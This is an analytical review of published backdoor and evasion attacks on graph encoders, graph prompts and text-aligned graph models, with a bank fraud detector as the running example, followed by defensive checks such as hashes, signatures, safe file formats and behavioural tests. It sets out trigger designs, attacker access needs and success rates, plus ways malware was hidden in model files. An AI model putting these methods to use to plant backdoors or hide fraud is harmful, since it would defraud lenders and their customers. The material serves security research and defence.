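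An attack through a shared encoder is therefore harder to aim at a particular victim than an attack on a GNN built for one bank, but it can reach many victims if it succeeds. The attacker also has to tamper with something upstream and later attach nodes to a downstream user's graph. A criminal group that already opens accounts at many banks could easily do the second step, but a rival developer or a vandal with no access to any bank's payment network could not.

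### What is different from language models

An attacker can use a rare word as the trigger for a language model and expect every copy of the model to receive it in the same form. Numerical graph features can't serve as a fixed trigger in this way, because their meaning changes from graph to graph.

Luo and colleagues note that rare words also help a backdoor last, because fine-tuning is less likely to change the weights associated with them. A GNN applies the same weights to every node, so it has no obvious equivalent of a rare word. The attacker instead has to find weights that fine-tuning barely changes.

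The output differs as well. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a language model can choose in advance an answer, such as "approve", that will mean much the same to most users, but an encoder's output has no task-specific meaning until a user trains a head on it.

Graph models that use text are closer to language models in both respects. GraphCLIP compares each node with a written description of every class, so an attacker who guesses that a lender will write something like "honest account" has a target before the lender labels anything. Lin and colleagues attack this kind of model by pulling triggered nodes towards the text of their target class. The class descriptions that let such a model work without labels also give the attacker most of the information missing in Luo and colleagues' scenario.

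## Experiments with tampered pre-trained encoders

Attacks on pre-trained graph encoders published between 2020 and 2026 required less and less knowledge of the user's task. GTA, the earliest, requires a sample of the user's data, and GCBA requires a few examples of the class the attacker wants. CrossBA and GFM-BA (the attack by Luo and colleagues introduced in the previous section) require no data from the user.

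### GTA and a sample of the user's data

*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who takes a clean pre-trained GNN, changes its weights and offers it to users. The attacker doesn't know which classifier a user will add or how the user will fine-tune the model, but has a small labelled sample from the user's task.

One test used a public encoder pre-trained on 456,000 molecules from the chemical database ChEMBL. The simulated users wanted to separate active from inactive compounds in two smaller datasets, AIDS and Toxicant. For each dataset, they fine-tuned every weight on 40% of the molecules, or 800 for AIDS and about 4,100 for Toxicant.

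| Attacker's share of the dataset | AIDS: molecules | AIDS: success rate | AIDS: accuracy lost (points) | Toxicant: molecules | Toxicant: success rate | Toxicant: accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4 | 94.4% | 1.5 | 21 | 92.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 20 | 99.0% | 1.2 | 103 | 96.4% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 100 | 100% | 0.3 | 516 | 99.2% | 0.0 |

On the AIDS dataset, an attacker with four molecules planted a backdoor that survived fine-tuning on 200 times as many molecules. The user's choice of classifier also made little difference. On the Toxicant dataset, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three other common types of classifier.

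These results show that a hidden rule in altered weights can remain after full fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence about drug safety, because the trigger replaces part of the molecule. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check whether a compound with the new structure could exist. Even if it could, it would be a different compound, so its new label might be correct.

A more realistic test used Android apps. The model had to recognise malware from a graph showing which parts of a program call which others. The researchers altered real apps, then installed them to check that they still worked. The attack succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 100% when the researchers could change the graph freely, although the dataset contained only 211 apps. On a graph of Bitcoin transactions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. However, the attacker in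 that test had the whole graph and the user's classifier, which an outsider would struggle to get from a bank.

Xi and colleagues also suggest that encoders that transfer well tend to be more vulnerable, but their results for GTA offer little support for this. The ChEMBL encoder was up to 3 points more vulnerable on AIDS than an encoder pre-trained on a much smaller dataset, but up to 3.4 points less vulnerable on Toxicant.

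### GCBA with and without tampering

In *Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked encoders trained by comparing altered copies of a graph. Their attacker needs several examples of the target class, so a fraudster would need to know of a few accounts that the bank considers honest. The trigger is a single node attached to the target.

In one version of the attack, the attacker changes the encoder's weights. In another, the attacker leaves the encoder unchanged and searches for a trigger node that already has the desired effect on it. In a third, which Lin and colleagues later used, the attacker tampers with the training graph. Zhang and colleagues tested each version on five datasets with three pre-training methods, for 15 combinations.

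| | Encoder changed | Encoder unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 82–100% | 65–100% |
| Effect on clean accuracy | Between 9.8 points lower and 4.3 points higher | None |
| Share of the trigger node's features the attacker could alter | 1% | 15% |

The last row matters most for judging what tampering adds. On Cora, 1% of the features is 14 keywords and 15% is 215. An abstract with 215 altered keywords would look odd to a human reader. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the limit from 15% to 4% on BlogCatalog, a social network, the attack's success rate with an untampered encoder fell from 92% to 57%. With a tampered encoder, it was still at least 82% at a limit of 1%. Tampering therefore lets the attacker use a much less conspicuous trigger.

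Changing the encoder lowered accuracy on Cora by about nine points with all three pre-training methods. A user who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop.

One trigger node was often enough even for well-connected targets. On BlogCatalog, at the 15% limit, a single trigger node switched 130 of the 143 nodes that had between 40 and 49 neighbours. An old account with many trading partners is therefore not necessarily safe from this kind of attack, even though a plain average would give one new partner little weight.

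Zhang and colleagues also show that a success rate can overstate an attack's effect. Some nodes count as successes even if the trigger does nothing, because a clean model already assigns them to the attacker's target class. In one test on the citation graph DBLP, where the attacker had tampered with the training data, the success rate fell from 95.3% to 73.3% once the researchers excluded those nodes. The papers on CrossBA and GFM-BA don't report this corrected figure.

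### How CrossBA's 100% becomes 14.29%

*Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for examples of the target class. The attacker controls pre-training but knows nothing about the user's graph, task or method of adaptation. The user freezes the encoder and trains a graph prompt with a few labels.

The experiments covered three prompt methods and several kinds of change between pre-training and use, such as pre-training an encoder on a shopping graph and using it on a citation graph. The reported attack success rates were above 87% in all these tests, and accuracy was at most 6 points below that of a clean encoder. In some tests the tampered encoder was about 15 points more accurate than the clean one, which suggests that with so few labels, accuracy varies more by chance than because of the tampering. Removing links between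 dissimilar nodes, a standard way to clean a graph, still left attack success rates above 70%.

Luo and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they used CrossBA on MDGPT, an earlier model by some of the researchers behind SAMGPT. Accuracy on Cora fell from 60.9% with the untampered model to 42.4%. Part of the loss may occur because CrossBA trains the encoder with a contrastive objective, while MDGPT normally uses link prediction.

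The more serious limitation is that the attacker can't choose the class. If the trigger always leads to "neural networks" on Cora, an attacker who wants that subject succeeds every time, and one who wants any of the other six never does. Averaged over the seven possible wishes, the success rate is

$$\frac{100\%+6\times 0\%}{7}=14.29\%$$

Luo and colleagues report both rates for CrossBA and compare them with GFM-BA, which does let the attacker choose. These are the results with GCOPE as the victim:

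| Dataset | Classes | CrossBA, any one class | CrossBA, chosen class | GFM-BA, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 100% | 14.29% | 90.4% |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 100% | 16.67% | 89.1% |
| PubMed | 3 | 100% | 33.33% | 100% |
| Photo | 8 | 74.0% | 9.25% | 84.5% |
| Computers | 10 | 79.8% | 7.98% | 78.5% |

Each figure for CrossBA's chosen class is the figure to its left divided by the number of classes. The gap between the two attacks therefore depends heavily on how many classes the task has. A fraud detector usually has two classes, so a trigger that always worked would still score 50% by this measure.

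For a lender, even that understates the danger. A fraudster who found that the trigger gets accounts labeled "honest" could use it to hide accounts every time. If the label were "fraudulent" instead, the fraudster couldn't hide accounts with it but might use it to get a competitor's accounts frozen.

### GFM-BA: choosing the class without knowing the task

Luo and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) considered the same kind of attacker as in CrossBA. They attacked GCOPE, SAMGPT and MDGPT on three citation graphs (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed) and two Amazon product graphs (Photo and Computers). They pre-trained each model on four of these and used the fifth as the user's graph, with five labelled nodes per class.

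The table gives the range across the datasets tested. In the middle two columns, an attack counts as successful if the trigger forces targets into one fixed class, no matter which class it is.

| Victim | Chosen class | Any one class, after removing links | Any one class, after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCOPE | 78.5–100% | 100% | Not tested | 54–66% |
| SAMGPT | 99.8–100% | 84.6–93.6% | 96.0–98.7% | 62–81% |
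| MDGPT | 93.2–100% | 81.3–92.4% | 97.8–99.3% | 61–79% |

The first column is the strongest evidence that an attacker can steer a shared encoder towards a particular answer without knowing the user's labels in advance. But the pre-training data included graphs closely related to the user's. When the user's graph was Photo, they included Computers, which also comes from Amazon, and when it was Cora, they included two other citation graphs. The attack relies on this resemblance, so it may work less well on a graph unlike the pre-training data, such as a bank's payment graph.

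The test sets for Photo and Computers contained only 100 nodes each, although the researchers repeated every experiment five times. A well-informed lender would probably not choose GCOPE or SAMGPT, since both performed worse than ordinary GNNs in the comparison by Platonov and colleagues. A high success rate against these models doesn't show how GraphPFN or ULTRA, which produce predictions differently, would respond. The experiments with GTA, GCBA and CrossBA don't cover a PFN or a knowledge-graph model either.

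### Trial and error on a live system

The attacker has to find a target embedding for the desired class by trial and error. There are 500 to choose from, and Luo and colleagues don't report how many queries the search takes. If the targets were spread evenly over the classes, an attacker would need an average of seven attempts to find a given class on Cora and two against a fraud detector. If the detector classified only one target in 50 as "honest", the average would be 50 attempts. A fraud detector could well require many attempts because its classes are so unequal, or it could require few because most ordinary accounts are honest.

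The success rates in the table appear to cover only what happens after this search, so they exclude the failed attempts that might reveal the attacker.

### Two defences in the experiments

To imitate a user who cleans the graph, Luo and colleagues removed links between nodes whose features had a cosine similarity below 0.1. This is a lenient filter. In the previous section, a fraudster made account P look honest by having an old account, S, send it a payment. With P at (8, 1) and S at (1, 10), the similarity is

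$$\frac{8\times1+1\times10}{\sqrt{8^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+10^2}}\approx0.22$$

so the filter would leave that payment in place. A stricter limit would remove more triggers, but also more genuine links between unlike accounts, which may be just what an investigator needs.

Cleaning sometimes helped the attacker. With GCOPE on Photo, GFM-BA's success rate rose from 93.2% to 100% after the researchers removed links. They don't explain the rise, but the filter may have removed some of the target's genuine neighbours and so given the trigger more influence.

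Fine-tuning the encoder lowered the attack's success rate by at most 4 points, on Photo with SAMGPT, and by 0.6 to 1.4 points in the other five tests. Luo and colleagues credit a part of their method that favours triggers likely to keep working when the weights change. But CrossBA, which lacks this part, lost at most 9.4 points in the same tests. Both attacks remained effective, perhaps because the fine-tuning was mild. It used five labels per class, which is only 35 labelled papers on Cora, and the researchers report results for a single learning rate.

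A lender with thousands of labelled accounts might change the encoder much more. A backdoor might still survive, as GTA's did after fine-tuning on about 4,100 molecules. But GTA's attacker had labelled data from the user's task, so the result doesn't show that GFM-BA's backdoor would survive similar fine-tuning. Neither study gives users good reason to rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

For models that had been cleaned or fine-tuned, Luo and colleagues measured only whether the trigger forced some fixed class, so it is unknown how often an attacker would still get the class they chose.

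### A backdoor that nobody planted

Like the second version of GCBA, GFM-BA exploits responses that a clean encoder already has, so the user's clean accuracy stays intact.

Whether GFM-BA is a backdoor attack depends on the definition. The hidden behaviour needs a trigger, as a backdoor does, but nobody put it there. Luo and colleagues write that the "latent backdoor logic" is already present in the encoder. Security researchers normally use the term "evasion attack" for changing an input to mislead an untampered model. Luo and colleagues apply that term to CrossBA, arguing that its attacker can't choose the class, but it suits GFM-BA better because CrossBA alters the weights.

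"Existing weakness" is a more useful name for the user, because it calls for different precautions than tampering does. An honest developer's signature can reveal later tampering, as in GTA, but it doesn't protect against GFM-BA, which works on the developer's original file. Zhang and colleagues designed the tamper-free version of their attack for cases where a provider protects its files with checksums.

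GFM-BA requires a copy of the encoder and the graphs used to train it. When both are public, anyone who downloads them, not just the supplier, could in principle search for triggers, so the risk remains even if the developer is trustworthy. A planted backdoor, by contrast, is mainly useful to whoever planted it or learns the trigger.

Graph models can have such weaknesses even when no one has tampered with them. In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) attacked six public models by changing only their inputs: GraphAny, OpenGraph, AnyGraph, One for All, ZeroG and GFT. GraphAny, One for All and ZeroG each lost more than half of their correct predictions on at least one dataset. In one test on GraphAny, changing about four feature values per node was enough to do this, while random changes of the same size had little effect.

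Kumar and Mishra give their attacker more access than most fraudsters would have. The attack on GraphAny edits the features of existing nodes, and the attacks on One for All and ZeroG edit the written descriptions of the classes, which a lender would normally control. They also didn't require changes to features or links to be inconspicuous, and they counted any wrong answer as a successful attack. Their results therefore show what is possible with this much access. Kumar and Mishra could detect many of the altered inputs.

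They also compared these models with ordinary GNNs by disturbing the embeddings directly. The GNNs failed when the disturbance reached 48% to 70% of the embedding's length. GraphAny and AnyGraph failed within this range, at 62% and 56%. OpenGraph failed at only 12%, and further tests traced this to the step that makes different graphs readable by one model. Apart from OpenGraph, the foundation models were mostly no more fragile than an ordinary GNN by this measure.

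A lender that trains its own GNN therefore avoids a supplier's planted backdoor, but its model may still have similar weaknesses. These would probably be harder for an outsider to exploit without a copy of the weights. When Zhang and colleagues tested triggers on encoders other than the one they were made for, the triggers found without tampering with the encoder transferred less reliably than those from their other attacks.

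## Experiments with tampered prompts, text encoders and training graphs

Even if a user downloads a clean encoder, an attacker can tamper with the other parts the user has to add to it. Researchers have tested such attacks on the graph prompt that adapts an encoder to a task, the text encoder that turns descriptions into features, and public graphs used to train new models.

### A tampered prompt on a clean encoder

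*Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can't change the encoder but supplies the user with a prompt and a head. A prompt contains very few numbers, but a backdoor could still fit in one. In GraphPrompt, one of the three prompt methods tested, it could be in the learned numbers that multiply each entry of an embedding.

Suppose the bank's embeddings had a third entry that is 0 for ordinary accounts and rises to 1 when certain accounts are attached. The example head, with weights of 1.5 and −1, gets a third weight of −1. An untampered prompt of (1, 1, 1) leaves the embeddings unchanged, while a tampered prompt of (1, 1, 6) multiplies the third entry by six.

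| Account P | Embedding | Probability of fraud, honest prompt | Probability of fraud, tampered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trigger | (3, 2, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| With trigger | (3, 2, 1) | 0.82 | 0.03 |

Both prompts give the same answers for ordinary accounts, so an accuracy test can't distinguish them.

Lin and colleagues tested the TGPA attack, which attaches seven nodes to each target, on three citation graphs with 100 labelled papers per class. Across the nine combinations of graph and prompt method, it succeeded 70.8% to 100% of the time, and accuracy was at most 2.9 points below that of a normal prompt. The attack worked less well when they replaced the tampered prompt with a normal one plus random noise. The tampered prompt therefore contributes to the attack, which doesn't depend only on weaknesses that the clean encoder already had.

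They also tested what happens if the user changes some of the supplied parts. These are the success rates with GraphPrompt:

| What the user does | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the prompt and head as supplied | 91.3% | 94.2% | 88.3% |
| Keeps the prompt but makes a new head | 81.0% | 87.5% | 81.0% |
| Keeps the prompt and fine-tunes the head | 76.3% | 78.1% | 74.6% |
| Fine-tunes the prompt only | 89.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
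| Fine-tunes the prompt and the head | 80.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Removes links between unlike nodes | 93.6% | Not tested | 91.4% |

Lin and colleagues write that fine-tuning the head lowered the success rate by "less than 5%", but their figures show a drop of 14 to 16 points. The attack still worked about three times in four. A completely new head weakened the attack less than an adjusted one, which is odd, so differences of several points between the rows may come from the set-up. GraphPrompt's head is also unusually simple. It stores only the average embedding of each class, so the user has little to retrain.

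Removing links between unlike nodes also lowered accuracy more with the tampered prompt than with an honest one. On Pubmed, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 62.4% with the tampered prompt but stayed at about 71% with the honest one. On Cora, it fell by 4.6 points with the tampered prompt and 0.9 with the honest one. A user who trained a second prompt for comparison might notice the difference, though two graphs are too few to show that this test is reliable.

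The attacker in these experiments knows the encoder, the user's task, the prompt method and the user's graph. An outsider would rarely have a bank's payment graph, but a company the bank hires to adapt a model would need it.

Song, Singh and Palanisamy (2024) consider that kind of insider in *Krait*. The attacker may be a developer who offers prompt tuning as a service, or a customer who submits malicious prompts to such a service. They attack All-in-One, whose prompts, like most triggers, are small attached graphs, so an attacker can pass off a trigger as a prompt. In the case most favourable to the attacker, where the goal was only to make the model misclassify one particular class as another, tampering with two training nodes was enough for a 100% success rate. Hiding fraud is this kind of task, because the fraudster only needs the model to classify fraudulent nodes as honest.

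### A tampered prompt for GraphCLIP

GraphCLIP matches nodes to written class descriptions, and its prompt is a vector added to every node's features. In *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025) attacked the official GraphCLIP weights with a tampered prompt. They assume the attacker can edit a node's text but can't set its numerical features directly, which is realistic for a system that accepts text and embeds it automatically.

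The trigger in their attack, DTGBA, has two parts. A language model rewrites the target's text slightly, and the attacker attaches one or three nodes whose text comes from a pool of existing texts. The table shows results for prompts trained on five labelled papers per class.

| | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with an honest prompt | 71% | 72% |
| Accuracy with the tampered prompt | 69% | 70% |
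| Success rate, three attached nodes | 94% | 94% |
| Success rate, one attached node | 84% | 79% |
| Success rate after the user fine-tunes the prompt | 56% | 50% |
| The same, for a version built to resist fine-tuning | Up to 73% | Up to 89% |

Some of the attack's success on Cora may come from the rewritten text alone. Xue and colleagues trained an ordinary text classifier, with no backdoor, on embeddings from the same language encoder. The rewritten texts moved 39% of Cora's papers into the attacker's class, but only 9% of CiteSeer's. The attached nodes had a larger effect on both datasets.

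Fine-tuning weakened this attack much more than it weakened TGPA, and it needed only ten clean labels per class. But a user with that many labels has little reason to download a prompt and risk a possible backdoor. On Cora, the fine-tuned download reached 73.7% accuracy, about three points higher than the 70.8% reached by an untampered prompt trained on ten labels per class.

Xue and colleagues also tested the attack without assuming that the attacker has the user's graph. They trained the tampered prompt on one graph and tested it on another with the same classes. The attack succeeded 89% of the time from Cora to CiteSeer and 87% from CiteSeer to Cora. They then tried two social networks where the task was to tell bots from humans, which is closer to fraud detection, and the attack succeeded 97% and 100% of the time. However, the clean model detected bots poorly, with 57% and 66% accuracy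 when guessing gives about 50%, so it may already have classified many bots as human without a trigger.

### Do people share graph prompts?

Both DTGBA and TGPA depend on the user accepting a prompt from someone else. Lin and colleagues write that graph prompts are "often shared or publicly released by others". Xue and colleagues call it a "dominant usage pattern" to download a model from a trusted source and then get prompts from platforms such as Hugging Face and PromptBase. Neither paper gives an example of a shared graph prompt.

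PromptBase is a poor example because its prompts are written instructions, while a graph prompt is a list of numbers, like the second bank's (−1.2, 2). The Decoder's *A new online marketplace sells prompts for DALL-E 2 and GPT-3* describes it as a marketplace for text and image generator prompts, initially priced at $1.99 to $5 each. G2's *Prompbase*, a more recent listing, counts over 310,000 prompts in text, image and video categories.

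The software for graph prompts also suggests that people train their own prompts. *ProG* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source library that covers five prompt methods. Users can download pre-trained encoders and prepared graphs, but they train the prompt themselves with one command. The instructions recommend that users pre-train the encoder themselves too, because changes to the datasets can make the supplied encoders incompatible. The library loads the prepared graphs with pickle, which can run hidden code, so the download is a greater risk to ProG users than a stranger's prompt.

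The lack of a market makes sense because a prompt fits one encoder, one set of columns and usually one task. The second bank's prompt corrected for that bank's standing orders and would be useless or harmful at a third bank. Owners of sensitive data also have a reason to keep prompts private, because *Dp-Gpl* shows that an outsider can use a graph prompt to work out whether a particular record was in the prompt's training data.

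The experiments show that a tampered prompt can work, but the usual account, in which the victim gets it from a public marketplace, is doubtful. A hired supplier is a much more believable source.

### How text can carry a fault into a new graph model

Training one's own encoder would avoid a tampered prompt or encoder, but not tampered training materials. Four of the people behind TGPA, including Lin, later developed STAG, an attack in which the attacker tampers with a text encoder and a public graph before the victim trains on them (*Trojaning the Alignment*, August 2026).

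Models such as GraphCLIP train by alignment, which pulls graph embeddings towards text embeddings. Lin and colleagues write the basic loss as

$$L=-\mathrm{sim}\big(h_\theta(G_i),\,e(T_i)\big)$$

where $G_i$ is the part of the graph around node $i$, $T_i$ is its text, $h_\theta$ is the graph encoder that the victim trains, and $e$ is the text encoder, which stays fixed. The text therefore does the job that labels do in ordinary training. An attacker who can't change the labels can still mislead the graph encoder by changing what the text encoder returns.

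In a hypothetical example, each account in a public graph has a written profile. An attacker wants the finished model to treat fraudulent accounts as honest whenever certain nodes are attached to them. The attacker can attach those nodes to some accounts in the training graph and insert a phrase into those accounts' profiles that the tampered text encoder places near "honest account".

| What the attacker changes | Surroundings of a fraudulent account in training | Text embedding to match | What the graph encoder learns |
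|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | Attached nodes | Near "fraudulent" | The attached nodes don't matter |
| Text only | Ordinary | Near "honest" | Nothing about the attached nodes |
| Both | Attached nodes | Near "honest" | The attached nodes mean "honest" |

In the last row, the victim's own training creates the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to know the design of the victim's graph encoder. In the experiments, the attacker prepared the attack on a simple five-layer GNN, while the victims trained graph transformers with three or twelve layers.

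Lin and colleagues checked this explanation with GraphCLIP on Cora by measuring the share of nodes whose embeddings were closer to the description of the attacker's class than to that of their own. The share was 6% with clean training, 6% when only the graph carried a trigger, and 5% when only the text did, but it rose to 97% when the attack coordinated triggers in both.

### Attacks from one side

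If the explanation is right, an attacker with access to only the graph side or only the text side should do badly. To test this, Lin and colleagues adapted CrossBA, from the previous section, to attack through the graph, and a method called PoisonPrompt to attack through the text. They attacked GraphCLIP, a similar model called G2P2, and GraphGPT, which passes graph embeddings to a large language model that produces the answer.

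On Cora and the larger citation graph OGB-arxiv, the graph-side attack succeeded 25.8% to 42.7% of the time and the text-side attack 1.7% to 31.4%. Both often visibly reduced the model's accuracy. The graph-side attack lowered GraphCLIP's accuracy on Cora from 67.3% to 13.8%, and the text-side attack lowered GraphGPT's from 92.5% to 25.5%, drops so large that a user who ran any accuracy test would reject these models.

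One-sided attacks look more dangerous with results from two more datasets, CiteSeer and the Wikipedia graph WikiCS. The table gives the range across all four datasets.

| Victim | Success, graph side only | Success, text side only | Success, STAG | Largest loss of accuracy with STAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCLIP | 32.2–76.6% | 4.5–31.4% | 92.4–100% | 2.3 points |
| GraphGPT | 25.8–35.6% | 1.7–12.3% | 93.6–100% | 0.1 points |
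| G2P2 | 33.2–63.3% | 3.6–16.5% | 100% | 3.4 points |

The 76.6% comes from GraphCLIP on WikiCS, where accuracy was 59.5%, slightly above the clean model's 58.5%. On CiteSeer, the same attack succeeded 61.4% of the time, again with no loss of accuracy. So even when the text is clean, tampering with the graph can sometimes plant a backdoor in the graph encoder that an accuracy test would miss. Lin and colleagues don't discuss these exceptions, which aren't visible in their averages.

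### STAG against three filters

STAG succeeded at least 92.4% of the time for every victim and dataset. Lin and colleagues also tried three ways of cleaning the graph. One removes links between nodes with dissimilar features, another removes the 3% of nodes whose features look most unusual, and the third removes the 3% of links that fit the graph's structure least well. Averaged over the three victims, STAG still succeeded at least 95.2% of the time on Cora and 96.6% on OGB-arxiv.

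Part of the reason is that the attached nodes look ordinary. A language model writes their text in the style of the attacker's class while keeping key terms from the target's text. On a standard measure of how predictable a text is, where lower scores mean more natural text, these nodes scored 58.4 and genuine ones scored 53.4. The attack also keeps the number of links around each target close to normal.

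But the filters may have been too weak for the amount of tampering. The main experiments used a poisoning rate of 40% and attached eight nodes to each target. If the rate refers to the labelled training papers, the attacker altered about 650 papers on Cora and added about 5,200 nodes to the original 2,708. Removing 3% of the enlarged graph's nodes would remove at most about 240 of the attacker's and leave more than 95% of them in place. The maintainers of a public graph would surely notice if a contributor nearly tripled its size. Lin and colleagues report that the attack is already strong at a rate of 10%, but on Cora that would still mean adding about 1,300 nodes.

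The attack also produces duplicate text, which none of the filters checks for. All eight nodes attached to a target have the same text, so comparing the text of a node's neighbours should reveal them. An attacker could vary the wording, but the experiments don't show how well the attack would work then.

It is also unknown whether a STAG backdoor would still work when the model is used on a different graph. The victims trained and tested their models on parts of the same graph, whereas foundation models are meant to be used on other graphs.

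### Which attack is most plausible

The attacks differ more in the access they need than in how often they succeed.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What the attacker has to know | What the attacker adds to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGPA | A prompt, usually with a head | The encoder, task, prompt method and user's graph | Seven nodes |
| DTGBA | A prompt | The encoder and the classes, and a graph with the same classes | Rewritten text and one to three nodes |
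| Graph-side tampering | Part of the training graph | The public graph and the class to aim for | Attached nodes |
| STAG | Part of the training graph and the text encoder | The public graph and the class to aim for | A phrase and eight nodes |

For a lender, the most plausible of these attacks is a tampered prompt from a hired supplier. It requires only one dishonest partner, and the lender would give that partner the data needed for the attack. The supplier might have easier ways to cheat, such as replacing the encoder, but if it tampers only with the prompt, the encoder will still match the developer's original file.

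STAG requires the same victim to use both a tampered text encoder and a tampered graph. If one project in 50 used the encoder, one in 50 used the graph, and the two choices were unrelated, only one project in 2,500 would use both. An attacker could greatly improve these odds by publishing the graph with a recommended encoder. ProG's download is a similar bundle of graphs and pre-trained models, although its encoders process graphs rather than text.

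Tampering with the graph alone succeeds less often, but it is the more realistic danger for a team that trains on public text graphs, because anyone can edit a source like Wikipedia and the team has no supplier to vet. DTGBA and STAG both need text, so neither applies to the bank's 12 numerical statistics unless the bank converts them into written descriptions to use a model like GraphCLIP.

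## Checking a downloaded model and limiting the damage

A lender can check someone else's graph model at several points, from before the download until after the model is in use. Each check can detect only some kinds of tampering.

### Comparing it with a model of one's own

Comparing the downloaded model with a tuned GNN is also useful for security. If the lender's own GNN is about as accurate, the lender can use it and avoid the supplier's weights, prompts and loading code. GraphPFN's smallest lead in the tests by Platonov and colleagues was one point, and a lead that small may not be worth taking on a new supplier.

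The GNN is worth keeping even if the lender chooses the downloaded model. It can take over if the lender has to withdraw that model, and it serves as a baseline for some of the tests below.

### Pinned versions and hashes

The lender should open the model's page from a link in the paper or on the developer's site, because a search on the hub may lead to an imitation. It should then pin the version by telling the loading software to fetch one exact version of the repository instead of the latest.

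In one of the attacks on Hugging Face in November 2026, according to Düzgün, the attacker uploaded two language models with a Windows program hidden at the end of each file. The attacker later changed the models' templates so that every answer began with a command that would unpack and start the program. Someone who had pinned the original version would not have received the changed template, but the hidden program would still have been on their disk.

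A hash makes the pin stricter. The lender stores the hash of the file it has tested and refuses any later copy with a different hash. But Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a stored hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was stored, not that it was ever the right file. A hash on the download page is weak evidence of that, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A hash that the developer published somewhere else, such as in the paper, is better evidence.

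### What a signature proves

*Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) compares how sites that distribute software packages use signatures and attestations. An attestation is a signed statement about a file's origin, such as which source code and build process produced it, or who uploaded it. Many of these sites accept uploads from anyone with an account. If the site signs the files, its signature shows only that the download matches the upload, so a release uploaded with a stolen login token also gets a valid signature.

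Attestations give more information but can also be valid for a malicious file. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software. The earliest malicious releases came from the project's own release process and carried valid attestations. The attackers uploaded later ones with a leaked token and without attestations. A user who required attestations would have rejected the later releases but installed the earlier ones.

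An attestation for a package also doesn't automatically cover files the package downloads later, such as TabPFN's weights, so the lender would have to check those separately.

The software that checks signatures can also have faults. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, issues certificates that last about ten minutes, so that developers don't have to guard a key for years. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, describes how Sigstore accepted a defective public key for which one fixed signature was valid for every file. Because Sigstore also had a weakness in how it handled timestamps, an attacker who stole a single login token could have signed new files in the victim's name indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the problem. Anyone who checks Sigstore signatures needs the updated software.

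Signatures can cover model weights as well as packages, but ULTRA, GraphAny and GraphPFN don't seem to come with signatures. A lender that hires a company to adapt a model, however, can require signed files in the contract.

### File formats and isolation

Loading a safetensors file runs no code from the file. If a developer offers both safetensors and pickle-based .pt or .pth files, as ULTRA's does, the lender should choose safetensors. PyTorch, the library most of these models use, can also restrict pickle loading to what is needed to rebuild the weights, and recent versions do so by default.

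Datasets need the same care as weights. *ZeroGAR*, a benchmark for the security of graph models, stores its graphs as .pt files. A lender that downloads a graph in this format to test a model could run hidden code when it loads the file, even if the model itself is in a safe format.

The model's Python code is a separate risk, and ULTRA can't run without it. If the repository is small, a programmer can read the code, save a copy and use only that copy from then on. The lender should still load the model for the first time on an isolated machine or in a sandbox, with no internet connection, passwords or customer records. Malicious code then can't reach sensitive data or send anything out, and the logs will show any attempt to connect to the internet. If the weights arrived as a pickle, the lender can convert them to safetensors on that machine or in the sandbox and move only the new file to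 its own systems.

Testing a model in isolation may not expose code that waits for a certain date or for real data, so the finished system should also have as little access as possible. A fraud-detection model, for example, has to read account features and return scores, but it doesn't need an internet connection or permission to move money.

### Malware scans

A malware scan takes little effort and finds many known kinds of malicious files, but attackers can disguise files to evade it. In one of the two models with a hidden Windows program, the attacker added about half a megabyte of filler after the program so that a scanner checking only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the patterns that scanners look for.

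Even a valid safetensors file can contain hidden malware. Düzgün mentions research from 2021 that stored malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights. The malware does nothing until other software extracts and runs it, so it is mainly a danger if the loading code is also malicious.

A backdoor in the weights contains no program for a malware scanner to find. The remaining checks concern the model's predictions.

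### Accuracy on ordinary data

The lender should measure accuracy both on its own accounts and on a public dataset for which the developer has published a score. An unexplained gap between the lender's result and the published score may mean that someone has changed the weights or that the lender has set the model up differently, so it is a reason to investigate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, tampering lowered an encoder's accuracy on Cora by about nine points.

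A normal score is weak evidence that a downloaded model is safe. STAG lowered GraphGPT's score by at most 0.1 points, and GFM-BA leaves the encoder unchanged, so neither attack would stand out.

### Attaching nodes to test accounts

A behavioural test gives the model inputs that resemble an attack. Suppose the model correctly rates 300 of the lender's accounts as fraudulent. The lender copies the graph and attaches three new accounts to each of the 300, with features that a fraudster could produce, such as one small payment a day and an age of one month. It then runs the model on the copy and counts how many of the 300 ratings change to "honest".

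Suppose none of them changes. If attachments of this kind change a share $p$ of ratings in general, the probability of seeing no change in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099$$

The lender can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. With only 30 known frauds, the same calculation gives a limit of 9.5%. Testing each of those 30 accounts ten times would not lower the limit to 1%, because repeated trials on one account aren't independent.

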